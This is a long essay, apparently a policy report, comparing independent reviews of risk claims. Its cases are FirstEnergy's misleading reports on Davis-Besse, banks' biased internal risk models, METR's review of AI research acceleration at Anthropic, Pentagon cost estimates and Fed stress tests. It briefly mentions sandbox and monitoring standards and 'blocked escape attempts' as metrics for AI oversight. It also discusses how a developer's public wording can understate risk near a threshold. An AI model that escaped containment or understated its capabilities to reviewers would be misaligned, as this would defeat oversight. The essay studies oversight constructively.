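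Re-running FirstEnergy's calculation would not have revealed this. GAO's consultants did find an inconsistency. The company had assumed that an inspection misses a leak 5% of the time, but its own contractor's figures ranged from 6% to 11%. Correcting this raised the chance of a nozzle breaking off by only about 2%. FirstEnergy had also excluded four nozzles at the centre of the lid because it thought they weren't prone to the dangerous kind of crack, but all three cracked nozzles were at the centre.

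Two analyses can agree closely because both assume that the equipment is in the condition its designers intended. FirstEnergy's figure for the emergency systems, 1 in 370, was close to the 1 in 400 that a national laboratory had calculated separately for the NRC. The plant's sump collects escaped water so that pumps can return it to the reactor, and the standard model of the plant put the chance of a blocked sump at 1 in 20,000. After FirstEnergy found debris and unsuitable paint in the building, the NRC used 3% for a medium break and 20% for a large one.

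The NRC could have thought of corrosion without FirstEnergy's help. Laboratory tests had shown that boric acid dripping onto hot steel can eat away about four inches a year, fast enough to get through the lid in eighteen months. French plants had dealt with the problem during the 1990s. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, had published corrosion data in 1998, but an NRC official explained that the agency hadn't considered the data because the institute had never formally "submitted" the report. In 2000 an NRC inspector at Davis-Besse had seen a photograph of rust on the lid, but he didn't know what it meant and didn't pass it on.

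#### What the regulator could not verify

The NRC believed Davis-Besse was probably leaking. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager had acknowledged a leak was likely. The agency decided it needed more direct proof before it could order a shutdown, but only a shutdown would have produced that proof. An AI reviewer has much the same problem with an untrained model, because only training it would produce direct proof of what it can do.

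The regulator also relied on FirstEnergy for its inspection history, and some of what the company's staff wrote was false. In the agreement, FirstEnergy's subsidiary admitted that the Justice Department could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. In one letter, staff claimed that the entire lid had been inspected in 1996. The engineer who did that inspection had filmed it, and his film showed that the small openings around the lid made a full inspection impossible. He still assured the person who wrote the risk calculation that it was correct to assume a nearly complete inspection. In another letter, staff claimed that workers had cleaned the lid in 2000, but the workers had left substantial deposits on it.

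Anyone who re-ran the calculation with FirstEnergy's inputs would have reproduced the false claim about 1996, but a reviewer who watched the film, which was the raw data, could have seen the problem. The NRC's own estimate already gave no credit for that inspection, so this falsehood probably did less harm than the one about cleaning, which hid a strong clue that the lid might be corroding.

FirstEnergy's subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million, a penalty that an official said reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the regulator (Justice Department, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). A penalty about equal to the gain is weak under the deterrence condition, because if the requester keeps the gain, lying remains profitable on average unless it is certain to be caught. The NRC (2006) had separately imposed a $5.45 million fine, the largest in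 its history. Prosecutors also charged individuals, and a jury convicted a former manager, David Geisen, of concealing information and making false statements (Justice Department, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*). The threat of a conviction may worry an engineer more than a fine that the company pays.

The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced and argued that a regulator has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. That is true, since a single plant typically produces several thousand reports on its condition each year. GAO accepted that the law requires accurate information but thought the NRC shouldn't rely too heavily on that requirement. An AI reviewer with a handful of staff will have to rely on the developer even more, so it should choose a few important inputs and trace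 each one to its source.

The reviewer should also record any changes it makes to the calculations. When GAO's consultants asked how the NRC had reached its estimate, they got no answer until February 2004, and officials could then explain only what they could reconstruct. The NRC's reduction from 3.4% to 2% may have been sensible, but nobody outside the agency could check it.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

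Davis-Besse is a single, unusually bad case. Economists have studied thousands of bank loans whose risk the banks calculated themselves, and can measure how far those calculations favour the banks.

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Under the first international rules, Basel I, nearly all ordinary company loans needed the same proportion of capital, however risky the company was. Basel II, proposed in 2004, let banks that met certain conditions use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate reduced the loan's "risk-weighted" value, and therefore the capital the bank needed. Regulators wanted to use what banks know about their borrowers, but the rule also gave banks a reason to report that the borrowers were safe.

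Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied Germany, where banks gradually moved their loans from fixed rules to a system based on the banks' own risk models. For a time, one company could have two loans from the same bank, one under each system. The company's finances were the same for both loans, so a difference in its reported risk was more likely to come from the rules. Banks reported a lower chance of default for loans under their own models, yet those loans defaulted more often. Overall, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With an error of that size, a loan with a reported 1% chance of default would have a true chance of 1.5% to 2%.

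The interest rates suggest that the banks knew their models understated risk. They charged more for loans assessed with their own models, even though they told the regulator that these loans were safer. In the version of their paper published in 2022, Behn and colleagues also report that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

When several American banks share a large loan, each has to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for each loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, which is large given that the median estimate was 0.7%.

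For a typical loan, a gap of that size could change the risk-weighted value by 33%. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted loans, and those loans total $100 billion, cutting the total by a third would free about $2.7 billion in capital. Slides presenting the same research, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, give a maximum of 20%, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

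Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates moved with its capital. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that banks with little capital are just more optimistic, which would lead them both to lend freely and to report low risk. The bias was also larger for big loans, risky borrowers and private companies, about which outsiders know less. And the estimates of poorly capitalised banks were worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. These findings point fairly strongly to banks adjusting their reports to save capital, though they don't show that any particular bank lied.

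If all banks understate a risk by the same amount, comparing them with one another won't reveal the understatement, but comparing their forecasts with outcomes can. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng made the second comparison for trading losses. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed, typically, on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. If it exceeds that loss on ten days in a year, it has probably understated its risk. The study found that banks exceeded their reported losses more often after their capital had fallen.

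#### How far the bank results carry over to AI

The percentages describe loans under a particular set of rules and can't be applied to AI developers, whose risk estimates nobody has measured in a similar way. The incentives are probably similar, though, because a developer whose model is close to a limit that would delay its release is in much the same position as a bank that is short of capital. The bank studies suggest that the developer's estimates will be most biased in its favor when it is near that limit, and on the questions that outsiders find hardest to check, which gives a reviewer some idea of where to look.

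Reviewers can't wait for AI catastrophes the way economists waited for defaults, because thousands of companies can default without bringing down the economy, but one AI catastrophe would be too many. Reviewers can, however, score a developer on smaller forecasts that can be checked within weeks, such as the compute a run will use, the next checkpoint's score on a hacking test or the number of blocked escape attempts. A developer with a good record on these could still be wrong about catastrophic risk, but reviewers learn something useful if its forecasts are consistently too optimistic.

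Basel II requires a bank to complete a "parallel run" before using its own estimates to set its capital, producing them while the old rules still apply. A reviewer could likewise collect and score a developer's risk forecasts for a year before basing any decisions on them. A year is a long time when models change every few months, and the developer might behave well only until the trial ended. The trial would still be better than relying on a method with no record.

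A reviewer can also compare different groups' estimates of the same thing. Plosser and Santos had an average of only 2.4 reporting banks per loan, so a reviewer might learn a good deal from two or three groups that separately estimate a model's chance of passing a dangerous threshold. The groups should submit their answers before seeing each other's. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank expecting such a comparison may report what it thinks the other banks will say.

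The comparison with interest rates may be the most useful idea to borrow. German banks reported one view of a loan's risk to the regulator and set the interest rate according to another. AI developers also make forecasts for purposes other than safety, such as telling investors how much work a model will automate or deciding how many engineers to hire. If a developer tells a reviewer that its next model is very unlikely to speed up research, the reviewer should ask to see the forecast behind its hiring plan. A difference between the two wouldn't prove that the developer misled the reviewer, since companies also exaggerate to investors, but the developer should have to explain it.

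Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), who studied these models, conclude in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* that simpler regulation with strong capital standards would make the financial system more stable. The equivalent in AI would be a fixed requirement that doesn't depend on the developer's own risk estimate, such as the same sandbox and monitoring standards for every run above a certain amount of compute. Such a rule is easier to check and harder to manipulate. But it would repeat the fault of Basel I by treating a fairly harmless run the same as a dangerous one of equal size, and it would give developers a reason to find methods that produce capable models with less compute. The bank evidence seems to best support a fixed minimum set of safeguards, which the developer's risk estimates could add to but not reduce.

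## A rival analysis inside an AI company

A fixed set of safeguards has to be strong enough for a developer's next models as well as its current ones, so a reviewer needs to know how fast the models are improving. In autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring that pace, although the company had already published its own answer. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. In earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR had mainly looked for faults in the company's argument, but this time it produced its own figure for the pace of improvement.

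METR was concerned that AI systems that speed up AI research could suddenly lead to extreme and dangerous abilities. Faster progress also makes any approval go out of date sooner. A sandbox built to hold whatever a developer expects to train over the next year may be out of date in six months if progress doubles in speed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic therefore has to judge how large the speed-up is when it decides what precautions its next model needs.

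### What Anthropic had reported

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research substantially, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), a factor of 2 meant twice as fast as the work would go without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in its judgement because models now scored so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

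METR also read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

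Anthropic published two more figures before METR finished. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is about six person-months, compared with roughly four for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

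Developers normally keep much of what METR saw private. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR lists test scores for unreleased models, the compute used for training in many areas, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal documents about research that models had done on their own, and it interviewed about 15 key staff.

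However, Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a small number of cases, withheld relevant information altogether. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. They met with METR frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work.

A small team with eleven weeks could hardly have managed without that help, but it left METR's data less independent than its judgement. METR could easily have repeated any mistake in Anthropic's internal test scores, so the similarity between their answers is only weak evidence that either is right.

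### The estimate and its range

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

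In an invented example, scores rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, so the ratio is 1.9. The ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. If Anthropic's scores near the end of the earlier period were too low, and the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.4 even though the recent models haven't changed.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all the methods it tried. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The confidence interval excludes 1.1 because it covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method.

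METR then concluded from everything it had seen that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff didn't all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But thezvi notes that the team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it seems unlikely that they simply confirmed what they already believed.

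The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. That is a big limitation, because much of research is deciding what to try and noticing when a result is wrong.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

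A developer's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The most obvious is that the company has started to increase its training compute more quickly. METR had the compute data and was confident that this was not the cause.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It said this estimate was substantially uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that models were mainly helping human researchers rather than contributing on their own, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

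Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

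Even accurate answers would not show that the company was moving 12 times as fast. A researcher who can write code in a twelfth of the time may spend the time saved on less valuable work, or may have to wait for free chips before running the next experiment. In a survey that METR published in May, the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

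Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to ask the question. It defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as a benefit from AI equal to what the company would gain if it had no AI but its staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. A survey using this definition would probably get lower answers than the Slack polls, because respondents would have to account for the work AI doesn't speed up.

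METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. But it wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. If METR had stopped halfway through the eleven weeks, it might have published a different answer.

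### Comparing the two answers

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Research speed with AI and without it | "Not yet" 2 |
| Private version of the same report | The same | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Speed-up, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
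| METR, November | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 and before it | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November | Overall rate of improvement now and in March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Most of these figures are compatible. "At least 1.5" allows for 2. METR explained that it got 1.9 rather than Anthropic's 1.7 because it had included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The 1.7 also falls well inside METR's interval.

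The August figure and METR's overall estimate use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. If the old pace was 1, the pace is now 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace before AI alone doubled it. This assumes AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If it was already adding 10% then, the 1.7 becomes 1.8. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI hadn't doubled progress even if METR was right that progress had doubled.

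METR and Anthropic disagree mainly about how Anthropic described its August result. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR has the stronger argument. An estimate of 1.97 is weak evidence that the true value is below 2. If such an estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true value is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but the company still considered it plausible that it had passed 2, and a reader told "not yet" would not know that. The lowest option in Anthropic's February staff survey, "<50%", had a similar fault because it also covered a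 chance of nearly one in two.

The studies of banks suggest that a reviewer should most closely check estimates that fall just on the convenient side of a limit. One such estimate doesn't show that Anthropic slanted its public wording on purpose, and the company did give METR the more candid version. But if METR had seen only the public report, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the two versions differed.

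On the same day, METR separately critiqued the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a passage quoted by thezvi that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

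### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

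METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the table and the notes in its text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are.

It still leaves readers unable to weigh the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

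| METR's finding | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The scores of released models, but not those of unreleased ones |
| Faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause | Very little, since the compute records are Anthropic's |
| AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Whether the reasoning is plausible, but not the internal data behind it |
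| There is no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months | Whether progress has slowed by autumn 2027 |
| Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up | The public wording, and METR's account of the private version |

Readers may have most reason to trust the last of these findings, because it embarrasses Anthropic and the company had the chance to dispute METR's account of its private report before publication. The finding about bottlenecks is probably the hardest to rely on. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them, METR had changed its mind several times, and readers won't learn whether it was right until after they need to know.

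The redactions can reasonably be defended on safety grounds. If METR's evidence showed which methods had sped up Anthropic's research, publishing it could help every other developer go faster too, increasing the danger METR was writing about. But Anthropic would also have purely commercial reasons to protect that evidence, and an outsider can't tell how much of what it removed was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. A second group of reviewers with access to the full report could judge that without publishing any of it. thezvi backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would also put the evidence before someone whom neither METR nor the company had chosen.

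### How Anthropic responded

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were right because the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

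McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new steps on safety and security. He didn't announce any change to a training run or a release. Anthropic attributed its training delay that autumn to security, and it is unclear whether METR's findings played any part.

The assessment wasn't attached to a particular request, which limited what it could change. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October. METR was measuring the acceleration while the company was still producing the models that showed it. METR raised its doubts about the July models nearly four months after the date those doubts concerned, when newer models had replaced them as the company's most capable.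 For an assessment like this to affect a decision, the reviewer has to finish it before a specific run starts, or the developer has to agree in advance what it will do if the answer is above 2.

### What outsiders can estimate from public figures

Anyone willing to make assumptions could have worked out some of METR's answer months earlier. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that each line was as useful as before. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with him.

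A simplified version of such a calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and total output grows with the square root of the code produced. Eight times as much code then means 2.8 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has doubled. If coding is also only a third of the work, so that output grows with the cube root, output is only 1.6 times what it was. Anthropic's staff could narrow this range by sampling the code, but an outsider can only guess. Even if researchers' output doubled, the pace of progress wouldn't double unless they also had more compute for experiments.

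In April, another outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used the models themselves. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers began releasing these models in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so Epoch AI probably measured an earlier speed-up, and METR's doubling would be in addition to it.

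Anyone can repeat this kind of analysis, and no developer can redact it, but it leaves out unreleased models. thezvi points out that a reader who saw only the public models could reasonably have argued that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Public scores also can't separate the effect of AI assistance from that of extra compute or a good idea.

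The strongest challenge to METR's picture also comes from outside Anthropic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He uses data released by OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts had implied. Naam could not run the same test on Anthropic because it had released less detailed data. Anthropic could publish similar figures without revealing what was driving its speed-up, since they would show only how long a task its models can finish. Outsiders could then check whether the doubling that METR found on well-specified tasks also holds for ordinary research.

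## Rival analyses in defence, banking and electricity

METR could measure Anthropic's progress only because Anthropic agreed, and no decision depended on the result. Rival analysis is routine in American defence, banking and electricity, where a law or regulation sets out when it happens and requires the requester to hand over data. The Pentagon set up its independent cost estimators in 1972 and the Federal Reserve ran its first stress test on the largest banks in 2009, so there is now some record of how often rival analyses are right and how often anyone acts on them.

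### A second estimate for weapons

A military service that wants a new aircraft or missile also estimates what it will cost. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) explains why the estimate tends to be too low. Programmes compete for money within each service, and one with a low estimate fits into the budget more easily. A programme's manager can lower the estimate by assuming a lighter aircraft (analysts use weight to predict cost), bigger yearly orders than future budgets are likely to allow, or large savings from computer-aided design. Each assumption might be defensible alone, so the manager doesn't have to lie outright.

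The Pentagon created its Cost Analysis Improvement Group to catch such estimates. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) now does that work. Since 1983 the law has required an independent estimate before a major programme enters full development and another before production. The estimators can't work under the service that runs the programme.

CAPE's main advantage is its data. Contractors send it actual costs from their own business systems, and according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023), its database covers about 850 weapons programmes. An estimator who doubts the figure for a new missile can compare it with what earlier missiles cost, without relying on the programme manager's judgement.

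In the 1980s and 1990s, the Pentagon funded a weapons programme at the military service's own cost estimate unless someone objected. If independent estimators' figure for a large part of the cost was more than 10% higher, they usually raised the difference with the board reviewing the programme. They then had to argue item by item, for example about how much faster workers would get at building the weapon. If the official in charge agreed with them on an item, the service might have to budget more for that item alone.

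#### How often the estimators were right

McNicol, Tyson and colleagues (2005), in *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems*, compared both estimates with what the weapons eventually cost. They started with 63 programmes approved between 1985 and 1998 but found usable records for only 25. They called an estimate acceptable if it came within 25% of the actual cost, after adjusting for inflation and changes to the order.

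| | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates, in 17 programmes where they roughly agreed | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Service's estimate, in 8 programmes where the independent one was over 10% higher | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent estimate, in the same 8 programmes | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The independent estimators did well for reviewers who knew less about the weapons than the people designing them. Eight of the services' estimates proved too low, and the independent estimators had flagged six of them. They also raised two false alarms.

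The true detection rate may be lower. Costs rose by more than 25% in four other programmes where the estimates had agreed, but McNicol and colleagues blamed other causes and still counted the estimates as acceptable. If the estimators should have foreseen those overruns too, they caught only six of 12. The researchers also lacked the figures to score half of the eight disputed programmes, so they relied on judgement for those, and they call their results indicative.

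Only four of the eight independent estimates were acceptably accurate, and two were too low even though they were well above the service's figure. A rival analysis can therefore be a useful warning even when it isn't reliable enough to replace the requester's number.

The warnings had less effect on budgets. The Pentagon funded five of the eight disputed programmes entirely at the service's figure. It restructured a sixth, largely because of the independent estimate, but then used the service's figure for the new version. It adopted the independent estimate in part for one programme and in full for another. None of the decision memoranda that McNicol and colleagues found recorded which estimate the official had used, so the researchers inferred it from budget documents and, in two cases, from what staff remembered.

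Opponents of the higher estimates argued that a bigger budget is self-fulfilling, because the contractor will spend whatever it gets. An AI developer could make the same argument. Only one programme was funded in full at the independent figure, which was nearly double the service's, and its costs still ran 20% to 25% over budget. The researchers found no sign that the military had used a padded budget to add features without extra money. In this single case, the larger estimate was, if anything, too small.

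#### Did the second estimate reduce overruns?

Average cost growth in Pentagon programmes fell from 30% in the few years before independent costing took full effect to 16% in the decade after. The earlier figure comes from only 15 programmes, and the Pentagon made several other reforms around the same time. McNicol's 2022 study of 156 programmes found that cost growth dropped sharply after the reforms that began in 1970, but found no detectable effect from the many later changes, which included making the independent estimate a legal requirement. The study can't separate the estimators' contribution from that of the other 1970 reforms.

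Defence programmes approved between 1987 and 2009 had average cost growth of 37% if the defence budget was tight when they were approved, and 2% if it was generous. McNicol suggests that senior officials sometimes accept an unrealistic cost estimate despite credible evidence from estimators against it, because starting a programme on optimistic terms can look better than cancelling it or another one.

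The Pentagon gives CAPE and the 2009 law that established it more credit. It reports that median cost growth fell from 27% for programmes approved in the ten years before the law to 3% for those approved in the ten years after. The typical gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' also narrowed, from 6.9% to 2.1%. But the newer programmes have had less time to go over budget, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how tight budgets were. The gap may have narrowed because the prospect of a check deterred the services from making unrealistic estimates, as intended, or because the two sides came to share the same data and mistakes. Jones (2024) found that the variation in cost growth between programmes fell from the 1970s to the 2010s, which gives some support to the first explanation.

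DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* says CAPE still has a legal duty to make or approve these estimates. But its position is less secure than fifty years of practice might suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* describes a failed attempt by the House of Representatives to abolish the director's post. CAPE also lost 15% of its civilian analysts between 2011 and 2021. Payne, a nominee for director who had already served as acting director, told senators that CAPE had enough authority and staff but antiquated computer systems.

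#### An estimate without the requester's data

Outsiders can also produce a rival estimate without access, but the requester can then easily reply that they assessed a different system. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, estimated that the planned Golden Dome missile defence system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The White House's figure was $185 billion. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that the Pentagon had released few details of the design, so the CBO priced a "notional" system based on the president's order. The general in charge had already dismissed similar outside estimates, saying they described a larger system than the one he planned to build.

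He may be right, but the CBO's breakdown can be used to test how much that reply explains. Space-based interceptors account for about 60% of the total, and the general has said they may be dropped if they cost too much. Without them, the estimate is still around $480 billion, before adding whatever replaces them. The two totals don't necessarily cover the same years or costs. Even so, an outsider who itemises an estimate can ask the requester specifically what else it has left out.

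### The Federal Reserve's own forecast of bank losses

The Fed has more control over its rival analysis than CAPE does. It writes the scenario, builds the models and can limit what a bank pays its shareholders if the results are poor.

In a stress test, the Fed estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. Banks send it detailed records of their loans and other assets, and it runs the same models on every bank's records, so a bank gains nothing from having flattering models of its own. This removes much of the bias that researchers found when banks set their capital from their own risk estimates, but the Fed still relies on the banks for the data.

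In the first US bank stress test, in 2009, supervisors started with the banks' own loss estimates and adjusted them. They projected losses of about $600 billion at 19 banks over two years and told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. In later years, both the Fed and the banks published projections for the same hypothetical recession. The banks' own projections were generally more favourable, though the gap varied a lot from bank to bank. Because the recession is hypothetical, there is no outcome to show which forecast was closer, whereas a weapon's cost estimate can eventually be compared with its actual price.

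#### The power to object to dividends

From 2011 the Fed reviewed the largest banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks and could object to them. A bank whose capital would fall too low under the Fed's projections could reduce its planned payouts once before the final decision. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs both did so in 2014. The effect on decisions is clearer here than in the weapons study, because each bank changed its request after seeing the Fed's projections.

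The Fed could also object because a bank's own analysis was poor. In 2014 Citigroup's capital stayed above the minimum in the Fed's projections, but the Fed still refused the bank's capital plan, partly because it doubted Citigroup's ability to forecast losses across its global business. A requester that can be refused for poor analysis has a reason to do it properly, even when it expects to pass.

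A few weeks later, Bank of America discovered that it had overstated its capital by about $4 billion. The Fed, which had already cleared the bank's plan, suspended the planned increase in payouts and demanded a new plan. The Fed had missed the error. Its models were independent, but they started from the overstated capital figure, and a second model does not correct a wrong input.

Since 2020 a formula has largely replaced the objections. The further a bank's capital falls in the Fed's projections, the more capital it needs in normal times to pay dividends freely. The bank can ask the Fed to reconsider, and in 2024 Goldman Sachs got its requirement cut from 6.4% to 6.2% that way.

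#### The dispute over publishing the models

For years the Fed described its models only in outline because it worried that banks would copy them, or would buy more of the assets whose risks the models understated. Banks complained that without more detail they couldn't calculate their requirements, plan for them or challenge the models. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued, arguing that the Fed had to let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in detail and invite comments. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against the proposal because he thought it would weaken the tests.

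Outsiders cannot find the errors in a hidden model, and the Fed's models determine how billions of dollars of capital are used. But full disclosure has a bad precedent. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines the test that a regulator set for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. The regulator published its model as a formal rule and then failed to update it, and the model badly underestimated defaults before the government had to take over both companies in 2008.

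Miller and Moe's legislature did best by concealing what it would pay, and the Fed's old secrecy worked in a similar way. An AI reviewer could perhaps publish its methods but keep the particular test questions secret. Outsiders could then find flaws in the method, and a developer couldn't train its model on the questions. The developer could still exploit any weakness in the published method, so the reviewer would have to keep changing it, which the mortgage regulator failed to do.

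### Georgia Power's ten gigawatts

In Georgia, several rival analysts questioned the same request in public. Georgia Power is a privately owned monopoly that needs a certificate from the state's five elected utility commissioners before it builds a power plant. In July 2025 it asked for 26 projects with a combined capacity of 9,886 megawatts, an increase of close to 50%. Most of the expected demand came from data centres.

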